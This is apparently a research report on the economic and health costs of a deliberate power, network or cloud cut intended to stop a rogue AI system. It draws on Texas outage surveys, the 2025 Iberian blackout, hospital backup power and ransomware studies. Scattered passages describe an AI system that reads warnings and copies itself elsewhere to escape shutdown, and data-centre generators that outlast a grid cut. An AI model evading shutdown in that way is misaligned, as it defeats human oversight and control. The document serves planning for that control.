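The results below are in 2024 dollars per MWh, for an outage that starts without warning on a weekday afternoon. Small businesses are those that use less than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year.

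| Length of outage | Whole system | Medium and large businesses | Small businesses | Households |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $35,685 | $22,721 | $666,907 | $3,964 |
| 2 hours | $21,326 | $12,783 | $407,229 | $3,303 |
| 4 hours | $13,340 | $8,064 | $253,454 | $2,039 |
| 8 hours | $10,435 | $6,507 | $195,591 | $1,407 |
| 16 hours | $13,581 | $9,463 | $239,280 | $1,091 |

Brattle calculated these values by dividing the cost of an outage to an average customer by the electricity that customer would have used. The average small business put the cost of a one-hour outage at $1,268. It uses about 1.9 kilowatts, or 0.0019 MWh in an hour, so the value is $1,268 divided by 0.0019, or about $667,000 per MWh. An average household uses almost as much electricity but would pay only $7 to avoid the same outage.

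The system-wide figure weights each group by its share of electricity use, which is 30% for households, 3% for small businesses and 67% for larger ones. But small businesses contribute about $20,000 of the $35,685 because their value per MWh is high. Without them, the figure would be about $17,000. More than half of the official value therefore depends on answers from about 1,100 small firms. Utility Dive reported that the regulator's staff wanted to give this group less weight and proposed $30,000. The commissioners instead adopted the full $35,685 in August 2024 as a starting point.

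The value per MWh falls over the first eight hours because much of the harm comes early. The average medium or large business loses $7,413 in the first hour and about $9,600 more over the next seven. An eight-hour outage therefore cuts off eight times as much electricity as a one-hour outage but slightly more than doubles the loss.

Between eight and sixteen hours, the loss to the same business nearly triples, to $49,404, while the missing electricity only doubles, so the cost per MWh rises. The statistical model may explain more of this rise than real causes such as generators running out of fuel. For outages of two to sixteen hours, the model multiplies a firm's costs by a constant factor for each extra hour, and the published averages grow by 12% to 14% an hour. At that rate, the cost per MWh must fall until about eight hours and then rise, whatever happens in real firms. Brattle modelled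 day-long outages separately and found that they cost businesses little more than sixteen-hour ones, which makes a steep rise just before sixteen hours less believable. The national surveys show no such rise. The business figure from Larsen and colleagues falls from about $52,000 per MWh at eight hours to $31,000 at 24 hours.

### What would it cost to switch off Texas?

Suppose a government cut all power to a grid with an average demand of 50,000 MW, roughly that of Texas. In one hour customers would go without 50,000 MWh, which at $35,685 per MWh would cost about $1.8 billion. Over sixteen hours they would go without 800,000 MWh, which at the sixteen-hour value of $13,581 per MWh would cost about $10.9 billion. Using the one-hour value for the longer cut would give $28.5 billion, so the value should match the length of the outage. The survey's 95% confidence interval puts the sixteen-hour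 cost between $8.5 billion and $15 billion, allowing only for sampling error.

Berkeley Lab gives a higher estimate, "tens of billions of dollars", for a 24-hour outage affecting every customer in Texas. The Texas survey implies not much more than $11 billion for a full day, since it found that costs rose little between 16 and 24 hours. But multiplying the national ICE values for a 24-hour outage by the same 50,000 MW, using the Texas split between households and businesses, gives about $27 billion. National averages may be too high for Texas, where very large customers use much of the electricity and lose relatively little per megawatt-hour. A range of $10 billion to $30 billion for a day seems reasonable.

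The Dallas Fed's estimate of $4.3 billion for the 2021 outage looks low, since the sixteen-hour value would put the same quantity of lost electricity at about $13 billion. One reason is that the Dallas Fed valued household electricity at about a third of the $340 per MWh that households in the survey would pay even to avoid a three-day outage.

The cost also depends on who loses power. In load shedding, Texas power companies mostly disconnect customers on local distribution lines and spare those connected directly to the high-voltage transmission system. When Brattle leaves out the transmission-connected customers, it calculates a one-hour VOLL of $61,394 per megawatt-hour, over 70% higher than for the whole system. The largest data centres tend to connect to the transmission system, so ordinary load shedding could cost more per megawatt-hour than a complete blackout and still leave the AI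 running.

### Checking the method against Spain's blackout

Giorgi (2025), in *AEPIBAL analyses the blackout and recommends batteries, power electronics and new markets*, reports that analysts at AEPIBAL, a Spanish battery industry association, valued the electricity lost in the April 2025 blackout at about €3 billion. They multiplied about 138,000 MWh by a value of lost load (VOLL) of €22,000 per MWh. The European Conservative's *Spain's Government Downplays Blackout's True Economic Impact* cites lower totals of €400 million from CaixaBank's research arm and €1.6 billion from the employers' confederation CEOE. Divided by the same 138,000 MWh, these come to about €2,900 and €11,600 per MWh.

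The €3 billion estimate is probably too high. It equals nearly 70% of what Spain produces in a day, even though the blackout began after midday. VOLL can exceed lost output because it includes inconvenience to households, but that is unlikely to explain so large a figure. More likely, the estimate applies a VOLL for short outages to a long one. Planners often use short-outage values, and in Texas the eight-hour value is 29% of the one-hour value. If €22,000 is a short-outage value and falls in the same proportion, the cost would be about €0.9 billion, which lies between the two published totals. AEPIBAL also represents an industry that benefits from high estimates of the cost of outages.

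### How much does advance notice save?

A government planning a deliberate cut could warn people, as Californian electricity companies do before shutoffs to prevent wildfires. The Texas survey gives some idea of the savings:

| Customer and length of outage | Cost without warning | Cost with warning | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household, 1 hour | $7 | $5 | 23% |
| Household, 8 hours | $20 | $18 | 8% |
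| Small business, 1 hour | $1,268 | $703 | 45% |
| Small business, 8 hours | $2,976 | $1,923 | 35% |
| Medium or large business, 1 hour | $7,413 | $5,347 | 28% |
| Medium or large business, 8 hours | $16,985 | $12,315 | 27% |

With the same weights as before, advance notice would reduce the cost of an eight-hour cut to the 50,000 MW grid from about $4.2 billion to $2.9 billion. Businesses can reschedule shifts, finish a batch or move stock somewhere with refrigeration. Households can do less to prepare, and the national model leaves notice out of its household estimates.

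These savings depend on more notice than an emergency would allow. Each business stated on the questionnaire how much warning it needed and was then told to imagine receiving that much. Four hours would be enough for only 28% of small businesses and 23% of larger ones, while a day would be enough for 60% and 52%. The rest needed two days or said no warning would help.

The imagined warning also told customers when the power would return, which officials searching for surviving copies of an AI system could not promise. Notice could also make the cut less effective, because an AI system that can read the news would see the warning and might copy itself elsewhere before the power went off. Officials might therefore have to choose between a cheaper cut and a surprise one. In an accident, where no system is trying to escape, they could give notice more safely, provided the delay did not let the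 damage grow.

### Wide areas, long cuts and deaths

VOLL works best for short, local outages, the kind electricity companies usually plan for. Businesses answering the Texas questionnaire had to assume that each outage was "local to your facility", that staff could still work remotely and that the firm's other sites still had power. In a broad cut, a firm's suppliers, customers and staff could all lose power at once. Larsen and colleagues warn that their surveys also ignored the size of the affected area and were not designed for outages of more than 24 hours. Berkeley Lab built a separate economic model for multi-day outages in Illinois.

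Losses are also harder to offset in a wide outage than in a local one. If one shop loses power, its customers can go to a competitor, so the economy loses less than the shop does. If every shop in the region loses power, the sales may not happen at all. Adding up the individual losses reported in a survey may therefore overstate the cost of a small outage and understate that of a large one.

These figures barely reflect deaths. Brattle put the average cost of an outage at $3,680 for public safety customers, which include hospitals, fire stations and water plants, and $8,574 for manufacturers. The questionnaire asked about lost revenue, labour, damage and fuel, but not about patients' deaths. Households' answers were about what they would pay to avoid an outage, which is limited by what they can afford. Those with medical needs would pay more than others to avoid a short outage, but only about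 as much as others to avoid a longer one, even though the danger to them grows with time.

FEMA, the US disaster agency, values lost electricity and lost lives separately in its *Standard Economic Values Methodology Report* (2023). Anyone estimating the cost of a deliberate cut should also estimate deaths separately, and should allow for the weather. The Texas survey found no substantial difference between summer and winter, but its questions were about a "typical" day in each season, not extreme conditions like the freeze of February 2021.

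People's plans for a long outage also depend on power being available nearby. Larsen and colleagues asked households what they would do if everyone within 20 miles lost electricity for up to three days. Most said they would move some or all of the family to a place that still had power, such as a relative's house or a hotel. If a government cut off a whole region, many of these households would have no such place within reach.

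## What happens to hospitals and patients when power or computer systems fail?

Hospitals have generators, so in a regional blackout they would be among the few places that still had electricity. This protects many of their patients for a time, but it also attracts people whose medical equipment at home has stopped working. If a hospital loses its computers or network connections instead, the lights and ventilators stay on, but staff lose access to records, test results and prescriptions. A broad power cut would probably disrupt computers and networks too, while cutting a network or a cloud region might leave the power on.

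### What hospital generators supply

Hospital generators often power only part of the building. The US federal regulation *Condition of participation* requires hospitals to have backup power and lighting in stairwells, emergency rooms, intensive care units, operating rooms, and recovery rooms. It requires only battery lamps and flashlights elsewhere, although safety codes also require backup power for general patient rooms.

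Engineers divide a hospital's essential equipment into three groups, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Backup Power Keeps Hospitals Operating in Times of Crisis*. The life safety and critical groups, which cover safety systems and direct patient care, switch to the generator immediately. The third group, which includes operating-room ventilation and medical gas systems, usually switches after a delay. Connecting anything else requires a larger generator and more fuel, so hospitals have to consider whether each addition is worthwhile.

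Even a few minutes without power can kill patients on oxygen concentrators, machines that extract oxygen from the air and need electricity to run. A doctor in Sierra Leone told the Lancet Global Health Commission on medical oxygen that the generator sometimes took five minutes to start and that patients on concentrators had died in that time (*Reducing global inequities in medical oxygen access*).

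American hospitals must plan for 96 hours of emergency operation, but they don't need to store 96 hours of fuel. According to *Emergency Generator*, guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, they can shut down less important circuits to make the fuel last or arrange for suppliers to refill their tanks. The only minimum it gives is 90 minutes of fuel for generators that supply the life safety circuits. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs public health insurance for older and disabled Americans, requires facilities with fuel on site to plan how to keep their emergency power running unless they intend to evacuate. The agency's *FAQs Round Two* notes that states can set stricter fuel requirements.

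These plans work better in a local outage than in a regional one. A fuel company that can supply one hospital might not be able to reach every hospital in a region on the same day, and evacuated patients need somewhere to go that has power.

### When generators run short

Hospital generators failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Common reasons were flooded fuel tanks and pumps, mechanical faults and a lack of fuel to refill the tanks, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *As Hurricane Matthew Threatens US Powered for Patients Highlights Important Steps*. A deliberate power cut in good weather would avoid the flooding, but mechanical faults and fuel shortages could still occur.

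Hospitals in Portugal ran low on generator fuel within hours of the April 2025 blackout. The best account is *When the lights went out*, by Goiana-da-Silva, Madureira-Fonseca and colleagues (2025), several of whom helped coordinate the response. Portugal had no central system for monitoring hospital generators, so officials needed nearly five hours to find out how much fuel each one had. By then, major hospitals were reporting dangerously low levels. Fuel trucks needed police escorts because the traffic lights had failed and the roads were jammed. One of the country's largest maternity hospitals, Maternidade Alfredo da Costa, had an hour of generator power left at one point, and officials discussed taking diesel from government vehicles. They didn't have to, and the prime minister said afterwards that no hospital had reached its limit.

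Most Portuguese hospitals suspended planned operations, outpatient appointments and non-urgent tests to save electricity. Some also switched off their CT and MRI scanners, so the hospital service in Coimbra had to take in stroke patients from neighbouring areas. Haemodialysis, which filters the blood of people with kidney failure, needs purified water, so it stopped in hospitals where the water pumps lost power. Several smaller health centres had no generator. In the north, staff moved vaccines and medicines to a supermarket's refrigerators.

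Portugal had no detectable excess deaths from the blackout, so its hospitals seem to have coped. But the outage lasted only about ten hours, and one maternity hospital had an hour of fuel left, so it was not ready for a second day. The government's attempt to restore power to hospitals first also partly failed, as several areas without critical services got power back sooner. A government might have similar trouble exempting hospitals from a deliberate cut, because operators can't always supply one building without supplying the area around it.

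### Patients on equipment at home

About 4.6 million of the 62.8 million Americans on Medicare rely on powered medical equipment at home or on certain home health services, according to Crow's *HHS emPOWER Data* (2026), a presentation for Virginia's health department. The equipment includes ventilators, oxygen concentrators, home dialysis machines and mechanical heart pumps, but also electric beds and wheelchairs, according to HHS's *Medicare At-Risk Populations by Geography*. Many of the 4.6 million would therefore be in no danger for the first few hours. But the count leaves out nursing home residents and everyone who isn't on Medicare. A wider survey by the NYC Health Department found that 7.6% of the city's households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, and nearly 17% in some neighbourhoods.

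Oxygen concentrators made for home use typically stop as soon as the power fails, while portable ones run on batteries for two to eight hours, according to *Blackout in Spain* (Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues, 2025). Patients who need oxygen usually also have a cylinder, but cylinders vary in size.

People on ventilators can be in danger even sooner. *Health System Factors Affecting the Experience of Non-Invasive Ventilation Provision*, a New Zealand study of people with neuromuscular disorders, describes patients who breathe through a mask they can't remove by themselves and could suffocate if the machine stops. Hospitals had given some of them a backup battery, but one patient was told to buy his own for $700 and went without. A carer said no alarm in the house would sound if the power failed while the patient was asleep.

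Many patients whose equipment fails go to hospital. In *Effects of the August 2003 Blackout on the New York City Healthcare*, Prezant, Clair and colleagues found that failed breathing equipment contributed to a significant rise in emergency calls and visits to a New York hospital. Castro-Delgado and colleagues describe a rapid influx of home patients into emergency departments during Spain's 2025 blackout, and some hospitals set aside special areas for them. These patients mainly needed a socket or an oxygen supply, but they arrived when hospitals were already rationing electricity.

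At least one person in Spain, a 46-year-old woman near Valencia, died after a home ventilator failed. Goiana-da-Silva and colleagues cite reports that three others probably died of carbon monoxide poisoning from a generator running an oxygen machine. These deaths are a small share of the estimated excess deaths, and Konstantinoudis and Riou found little excess mortality on the day of the blackout. If equipment failures had killed many people at home, more of the excess deaths should have occurred that day. However, estimates for a single day are very uncertain, and most patients who relied on home equipment may have survived only because they could reach a hospital.

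Officials could send help to these patients but may not know where they live. In 2013, health officials in New Orleans used Medicare claims to identify 611 people with an oxygen concentrator or ventilator. Only 15 of them were on the city's register of people with special needs, and only eight were on the electricity company's, according to Finne (2025), in *HHS emPOWER Program*. In a 2016 survey by Dominianni, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*, 40% of New Yorkers with an equipment user at home said that person was registered with the electricity company, though only about 70 people answered.

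Medicare claims could now provide a much better list, but probably too late for the patients in most danger. Crow says Virginia's emergency planners should expect to wait 24 hours for names and addresses after an unforeseen event. By then, every portable concentrator would have run out. Privacy rules also require officials to delete the list within 30 days, so they can't keep one ready. A government planning a deliberate cut could request the data beforehand, but that would delay the cut and reveal the plan to more people.

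Dialysis patients have more time, because most are treated about three times a week and missing one session is less dangerous than missing several. Dialysis also needs water, and Goiana-da-Silva and colleagues report that the water supply in some areas took longer to recover than the power. Long outages are much worse. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, seven of the ten communities studied in *The impact of Hurricane Maria on individuals living with non-communicable disease* had no electricity for more than six months, and residents described failed ventilators and interrupted dialysis.

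Nursing home residents are also at risk over several days. A study in Florida after Hurricane Irma in 2017 compared 27,892 residents whose nursing homes lost power with 26,203 whose homes did not. Illness and death were more common among residents whose homes lost power, possibly because of heat, according to a summary in *Patients' views of the healthcare services during power outages in Pretoria*.

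### What stops when the computers fail

A computer failure can stop a hospital from working normally even when it has full power. A doctor who suspects a heart attack orders a blood test by computer, the laboratory identifies the sample from its electronic label, and the result returns over the network. When these systems fail, staff have to write out the request, carry the sample and telephone or collect the result. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) quotes a hospital worker who reported four-hour delays in a test for heart damage. Laboratory staff also described more samples with the wrong name or case number.

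Straw and colleagues reviewed 59 studies of cyberattacks on healthcare in 13 countries and searched Reddit for accounts by patients and staff. They identified 316 harms, including these:

- **Emergencies:** Doctors couldn't see allergies, earlier scans or current medicines. In some hospitals the pagers, telephones and electronic doors failed too, and staff described patients dying while colleagues tried to summon help.
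- **Cancer:** Radiotherapy stopped partway through courses that depend on regular doses. Where chemotherapy records were on a cloud platform, clinicians had to reconstruct doses from memory. Visits to one centre's infusion clinic initially fell by 63%.
- **Prescriptions:** People with migraine, chronic pain or mental illness couldn't get their usual medicines, and some patients went home from surgery without painkillers.

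The Reddit posts are anonymous. A clinician checked that each was relevant, but nobody could confirm that the events happened as described. The posts are useful for finding kinds of harm that researchers have missed, but not for estimating how common those harms are. Some cases are better documented. A 2024 attack on Synnovis, which runs laboratories for London hospitals, reportedly led to 170 incidents of patient harm and one confirmed death.

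Blackouts can cause similar failures. In Portugal, electronic records, prescribing systems and scan archives became inaccessible within minutes, and many hospitals returned to paper. In Spain, generators kept records available in many hospitals. A hospital's own generator can't restore a distant data centre or the network connection to it, so access to records during a blackout depends partly on where they are stored.

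### The CrowdStrike and Change Healthcare failures

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty software update that crashed computers around the world. Technicians had to repair each affected machine in person. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already monitoring American hospitals for ransomware attacks by checking every few hours whether their internet-connected systems responded. They detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34% (*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, 2025).

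The disruptions affected 1,098 separate services. Tully and colleagues classed 239 of these as directly relevant to patients, including health records, scans and fetal monitoring. Another 169 supported hospital operations, such as staff rotas. More than half were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify. Of the outages the team timed by scanning hospital networks, about 58% ended within six hours, but 8% lasted more than two days.

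Some hospital systems fail every day, so part of the 34% could be coincidence. But one of the two detection methods recorded 128 failures that day, compared with an average of six a day over the previous two weeks, which leaves little doubt that the update caused most of them. The method detects failures from outside the hospitals, so it can't show what happened to patients, and staff may have found ways to keep working. All the hospitals used Epic's records software, so the 34% may not apply to hospitals that use different software.

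Change Healthcare passes insurance claims and payments between American pharmacies, hospitals and insurers. When a ransomware attack shut it down in February 2024, hospitals and pharmacies lost a service they relied on even though their own computers still worked. Tully and colleagues cite this as an example of how an attack on one widely used company can cause nationwide disruption. An outage this wide is hard to study because few unaffected hospitals remain for comparison. Researchers measuring the harm from a national network cut would have the same problem.

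### Do patients die when hospital computers fail?

The best evidence on deaths comes from attacks with ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's systems until it pays. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2026), Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay linked a database of attacks on American hospitals to Medicare records. The number of patients treated fell by 17% to 24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34% to 38%.

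Patients in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have recently gone home. To allow for this, the researchers compared the two groups at attacked hospitals, made the same comparison at hospitals that weren't under attack, and attributed the difference between the two results to the attack. According to the published appendix, by Neprash and colleagues, criminals attacked the comparison hospitals too, but at least five weeks later, so the two sets of hospitals are probably similar.

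In an earlier working-paper version, also titled *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay examined 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. Using the same kind of comparison hospital, they found that the death rate rose by 1.2 percentage points, or about 12 more deaths for every 1,000 patients. They expressed this as a 36% increase over the death rate among patients discharged before the attack. Those patients were less sick, so the increase over the sicker group's normal death rate must be smaller than 36%.

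The working paper also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some patients who died in hospital may therefore have been likely to die within weeks anyway, though random variation could also hide a lasting effect. It is plausible that the attacks caused deaths, because deaths were most frequent in the most disruptive attacks, which forced hospitals to turn away ambulances or delay planned care. According to Straw and colleagues, the published study estimated that the attacks killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients over six years. The number is small because criminals attacked only about 4% of hospitals in that time.

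Neighbouring hospitals took in nearly all the emergency patients that the attacked hospitals turned away, and McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths there. A study of a single attack, which Straw and colleagues also describe, suggests that taking in extra patients can still do harm. At hospitals near the target, the share of cardiac arrest patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. The lower figure is 1 patient out of 22, so chance could have affected the result, but a few minutes' delay matters more in cardiac arrest than in almost any other condition. If power or networks were cut across a wide area, neighbouring hospitals would lose them too and could offer much less help.

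### AI tools and cloud services

Hospitals also use AI, for example to write up consultations, flag patients whose condition is worsening and decide which scans a doctor should read first. If the note-writing system fails, doctors can write their own notes, though this takes longer. Losing a warning system is more serious if the ward has come to rely on it and has fewer staff watching patients.

Straw and colleagues cite research showing that intensive care staff already often rely on ordinary software to calculate and adjust doses and interpret trends in a patient's condition. During an outage, staff have to do this by hand, which raises the risk of medication errors. AI would increase the danger if it took over more of these decisions and staff lost practice in making them.

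Cloud services could make a hospital vulnerable even to a cut aimed only at AI computing. If its records or chemotherapy plans are stored in the same cloud region as the AI system, the hospital loses access to them when the region is cut off. A hospital can prepare by keeping a recent copy of its records on site, which Goiana-da-Silva and colleagues recommend for Portugal.

### Who would be harmed first?

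| Time since the cut | No electricity | Electricity, but no computers or network |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | People on home ventilators without a battery; people on oxygen concentrators without a cylinder; hospital patients if the generator doesn't start | Patients who collapse while pagers and phones are down; babies in labour wards without working monitors |
| Hours | People whose batteries or cylinders run out; stroke patients sent elsewhere for a scan; all inpatients if fuel runs out | Patients with heart attacks, strokes, sepsis or major injuries who are waiting for results or blood |
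| Days | Dialysis patients; nursing home residents in hot or cold weather; people whose insulin has spoiled | Cancer patients partway through treatment; people who can't renew prescriptions |

The ransomware studies allow a very rough estimate for the right-hand column. If a network cut affected a region with 10,000 Medicare patients in hospital, 12 more deaths per 1,000 would mean about 120 more deaths in hospital. The true number could be lower, because ransomware often disrupts hospitals for weeks and also locks files stored on site, which hospitals could keep using during a network cut. It could be higher if the cut lasted for weeks, because no neighbouring hospital would be able to take the patients.

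## How long do phones, water and emergency services run on backup power?

In a blackout, many home internet connections fail at once, and most mobile base stations with batteries last between two and eight hours. Water supplies can last longer where gravity feeds them from high tanks, and police and ambulance radios may work for days if someone keeps refuelling the generators. Spain and Portugal restored power within a day after the April 2025 blackout, so most of these services never reached their limits. They would reach them if a government kept the power off for several days while it searched for copies of an AI system.

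### Mobile networks

Mobile phones connect to base stations, usually on masts or rooftops, which need electricity. In Portugal, base station batteries last two to eight hours, and generators support only the stations that operators consider critical, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*. Small stations in city streets often have no backup because there is no room for it.

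The most detailed record of how fast coverage fell comes from Ookla, which measures network performance. It uses background signal scans from people's phones to estimate how many users can't call, text or use data. Kehoe (2025), in *How Spain's Mobile Networks Performed During the Iberian Grid Collapse*, used these scans to follow the blackout hour by hour. Before the blackout began at 12:33, fewer than 0.5% of Spanish users had no service. The share was rising across the country within 30 minutes and reached about 12% on the worst-hit network after two hours.

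Losses then slowed for several hours before rising sharply again in the evening. Kehoe infers that operators had installed batteries in a few standard sizes, lasting perhaps two, four or six hours, so base stations failed in waves. Coverage was worst between 21:00 and 22:00, when more than half of users in many regions had no service. By then, probably only stations with generators still worked.

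The losses were smaller for Spain as a whole. In a companion article on Portugal, *From Vulnerability to Resilience* (2025), Kehoe puts the peak for Vodafone's Portuguese network at almost 70% and describes this as nearly twice the peak of any Spanish operator. Even the worst-hit Spanish network therefore seems to have lost service for less than half of its users nationwide. In Portugal, more than one in three users had no service at the peak, but the networks differed greatly:

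| Network in Portugal | Highest share of users without service |
|---|---|
| MEO | 16% |
| NOS | Nearly 30% |
| Vodafone | Almost 70% |
| DIGI | Over 90% |

Kehoe attributes MEO's result to large batteries at many of its base stations. DIGI's network collapsed within four hours and stayed down for more than a day, well after the power returned, probably because the central equipment in Lisbon that handles traffic for the whole network failed. Batteries at the base stations can't keep the network running if that equipment stops.

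Many phones that still had a signal were barely usable for data. People whose home internet had failed switched to mobile, while operators turned off 5G and reduced transmission power to save their batteries. TelecomTV's *Iberian outage highlights power security challenges for network operators* cites Ookla's figures for the share of users with a consistent connection, meaning at least 5 megabits per second for downloads and 1 for uploads. In Spain that share fell from over 90% that morning to 40% by 15:00, though most users could still have made a call then.

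The blackout also slowed the internet in Morocco, which never lost power. Some Moroccan operators send most of their international traffic through Spain, where routers and data centres had failed, and popular websites took over 20% longer to load.

British networks would probably fail sooner than Spanish ones. Only about 20% of UK mast sites have at least an hour of backup power and 5% have at least six hours, according to modelling by the regulator Ofcom quoted by the telecoms news site ISPreview. Ofcom used operators' data on each site, supplemented by its own estimates of backup. It calculated that about two thirds of people could make an emergency call during an outage of up to an hour. This is much higher than 20% partly because emergency calls can use any company's network. Ofcom redacted the equivalent figure for six hours from the published report.

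### Landlines and home internet

Old copper telephone lines carried electricity from the exchange, so a simple phone worked even when the house had no power. Fibre carries only light, so the customer's router stops as soon as the mains fails. In a letter to a member of parliament, Ofcom (2025) said it expects around four hours of backup in newly installed street cabinets, and more in areas with frequent long outages. The cabinet backup would help only customers who have a battery for their own router.

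Ookla's measurements show that many people kept a mobile signal during the blackout. *Consequences of the Iberian Blackout Stretch across Europe*, from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, concludes from an 83% fall in network traffic that most regions had no mobile or internet access. That doesn't follow, because a house with a dead router sends no traffic even if the network outside is working.

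### Ambulance services in Spain

Castro-Delgado and colleagues studied how Spain's ambulance services coped with the blackout. Each of the country's 17 regions runs its own service, and none had a plan for a power failure. The study draws on news reports, government information and internal reports from a network of emergency-care researchers, so it is better evidence of what went wrong than of how often problems occurred.

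In some areas, people couldn't reach 112, the European emergency number, even though a 112 call can go through any company's mast. Other emergency numbers were even harder to reach. In the northern region of Asturias, the ambulance service received slightly fewer calls than usual. Road accidents and failed medical equipment should have increased demand, so some people who needed help probably couldn't get through. Officials who judged the harm of a power cut by the number of emergency calls could easily underestimate it.

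Crews also had trouble reaching each other. They normally use mobile phones or TETRA, a digital radio system for emergency services. Some had older VHF radios, but staff rarely used them and often didn't know how. Managers struggled to call in off-duty workers because they had no alert system separate from the commercial mobile networks. Ambulance crews couldn't always contact hospitals.

During the blackout, failed traffic lights caused many minor accidents and delayed ambulances, and calls to free people from lifts overwhelmed fire crews. Ambulance services suspended non-urgent journeys and tracked each vehicle's fuel, oxygen and batteries. Vehicles stationed at hospitals could recharge from the hospital's generators. Police, fire and ambulance services cooperated well, but regions differed in how they helped patients on home ventilators. Some sent ambulance crews, while others left these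 patients to specialist hospital units.

No mass text alert went out. Castro-Delgado and colleagues note that patchy coverage would have kept an alert from reaching everyone, but coverage was much worse at 21:00 than at 13:00. An alert in the first half-hour could have reached most phones. A government planning a deliberate cut should therefore send instructions before the power goes off or right after, although sending them earlier would also give the AI system more warning.

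Emergency calls were also disrupted in Portugal, where the regulator Anacom found that access to 112 was severely restricted on landlines but continued wherever at least one mobile network was working, according to Lusa's *Portugal* (2025). The country's emergency radio network, SIRESP, failed too. The government then gave a team working on a replacement 90 days to produce results, as O Cidadão's *Rede de comunicações de emergência SIRESP marcada por polémicas e falhas* reports.

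Spain's TETRA networks seem to have lasted better. *Power outage*, an article on a personal website, says they stayed on because they had generators contracted for up to five days. This is weak evidence, and even if the article is right, some ambulance teams had only mobile phones.

### Water and sewage

Water systems usually pump water up to tanks or reservoirs and let gravity carry it to homes. When the pumps stop, the upper floors of tall buildings can lose water almost immediately, because they depend on pumps in the building. Houses on high ground tend to lose it next. Lower areas may have water until the tanks empty, which can take from a few hours to a few days depending on the size of the tanks and how much water people use. A town whose water flows downhill from a mountain reservoir may have little disruption, as long as the treatment plant has power.

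Sewage is harder to store. It flows downhill to pumping stations, which lift it towards the treatment works. If a station has no generator, its tank fills, often within hours, and sewage overflows into rivers or backs up into basements. In the 2003 blackout, New York discharged untreated sewage into its waterways, and much of Cleveland ran out of water because the city's water pumping stations lost power.

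Water can also take longer to return than electricity, as it did in parts of Portugal in 2025. Low pressure lets dirty water enter through cracks in the pipes, so engineers may have to refill, flush and test the system before the water is safe to drink.

### Keeping generators running

A generator can outlast any battery, but only with regular fuel deliveries. Most petrol stations in Spain couldn't dispense fuel during the blackout because their pumps need electricity. Suppliers with their own pumps and tankers can still deliver, but their drivers have to get through traffic, and somebody has to tell them which sites are running low.

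Phone companies have too many sites to refuel them all. Portugal had 13,089 5G base stations at the end of 2024, according to INESC TEC. Some backup generators in rural Spain need a technician to visit. This may be why the operator Movistar took almost a day and a half to bring the share of users without service below 2%, nearly twice as long as its competitors.

Spanish companies and other respondents to a consultation on new backup rules asked for guaranteed fuel, police support and safe passage in emergencies, according to the digital ministry's summary in *Memoria del análisis de impacto normativo del proyecto de Real Decreto* (2025). Most operators opposed any general requirement for backup power.

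### Backup rules since the blackout

Spain has planned the most specific rules. The first draft, described in *The Government submits to public hearing the royal decree on security* (2025), would have made each mobile operator maintain coverage for 85% of the population for four hours without mains power. After consulting operators and the competition regulator, the government reduced this to 75%, according to Telecompaper's *Spain to require anti-blackout batteries guaranteeing 75% mobile coverage*. Operators would have to reach 50% in the first year, 65% in the second and 75% in the third, the ministry announced in *Óscar López anuncia que el Gobierno obligará a mantener la cobertura móvil* (2026). Centres whose failure could affect several regions would need 12 hours of backup, and those whose failure could affect the whole country would need 24. In late October 2026 the decree had EU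 clearance but still needed cabinet approval, according to El Español's *El nuevo decreto anti-apagones permitirá que las 'telecos' compartan con las torreras* (2026).

These rules would have made little difference to most mobile users in April 2025. Only about 12% of users on the worst-hit Spanish network had lost service after two hours, and losses grew slowly for some time afterwards. The networks therefore probably came close to the new standard or exceeded it. The worst losses came more than eight hours after the power failed. The batteries would help more in short outages. The head of the mast company Cellnex told Ara (2026) that longer battery life was advisable for outages of two or three hours.

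The decree also covers large data centres. If the ministry applied the 24-hour minimum to them, a government that cut their grid power to stop an AI system would also have to disable the generators or wait at least a day for them to stop.

Portugal has recommendations but no comparable rule yet. A parliamentary working group proposed at least 72 hours of backup power for critical infrastructure such as hospitals, care homes and emergency services, according to Lusa's *Portugal* (2026). A generator supplying 100 kilowatts burns roughly 30 litres of diesel an hour, so it would need about 2,200 litres for 72 hours. The European Commission has advised households to keep a 72-hour emergency kit, including drinking water and a battery-operated radio or torch, according to Euronews (2026).

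Britain has not set a fixed number of hours that mobile masts must run on backup power. ISPreview reported that Ofcom put the cost of an hour of backup at every feasible site at £0.9 billion to £1.8 billion and did not consider this proportionate. In its revised guidance, Ofcom tells operators to take "robust measures" against power outages they might reasonably expect, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom Update Guidance on Power Backup and Resilience in UK Mobile Networks* (2026).

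Spain's ministry estimated that its stricter first draft would cost companies only €51 million to €73 million. Spanish networks already have more batteries than British ones, and operators can meet a population-coverage target without upgrading every mast. Even so, the Spanish estimate seems too low, since it is less than a tenth of the British one.

### Why grid crews need phones

Engineers need communications to restore a grid, but most communications networks depend on grid power. Control room operators use data links to work switches at distant substations. If a link fails, a crew has to drive to the substation and work the switch by hand, coordinating with the operators by phone or radio. Operators also have to reconnect customers gradually, because reconnecting too many at once can make a small, newly restarted section of the grid collapse again. Poor communications therefore slow the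 restoration, which gives more batteries time to run out.

*Informe de recomendaciones y medidas incidente*, a report by Spain's competition regulator, CNMC, lists faults in remote-control systems among the problems in restoring power. It also mentions communication difficulties between the national grid operator and local distribution companies, and between those companies and their own sites, but describes the restoration as fast.

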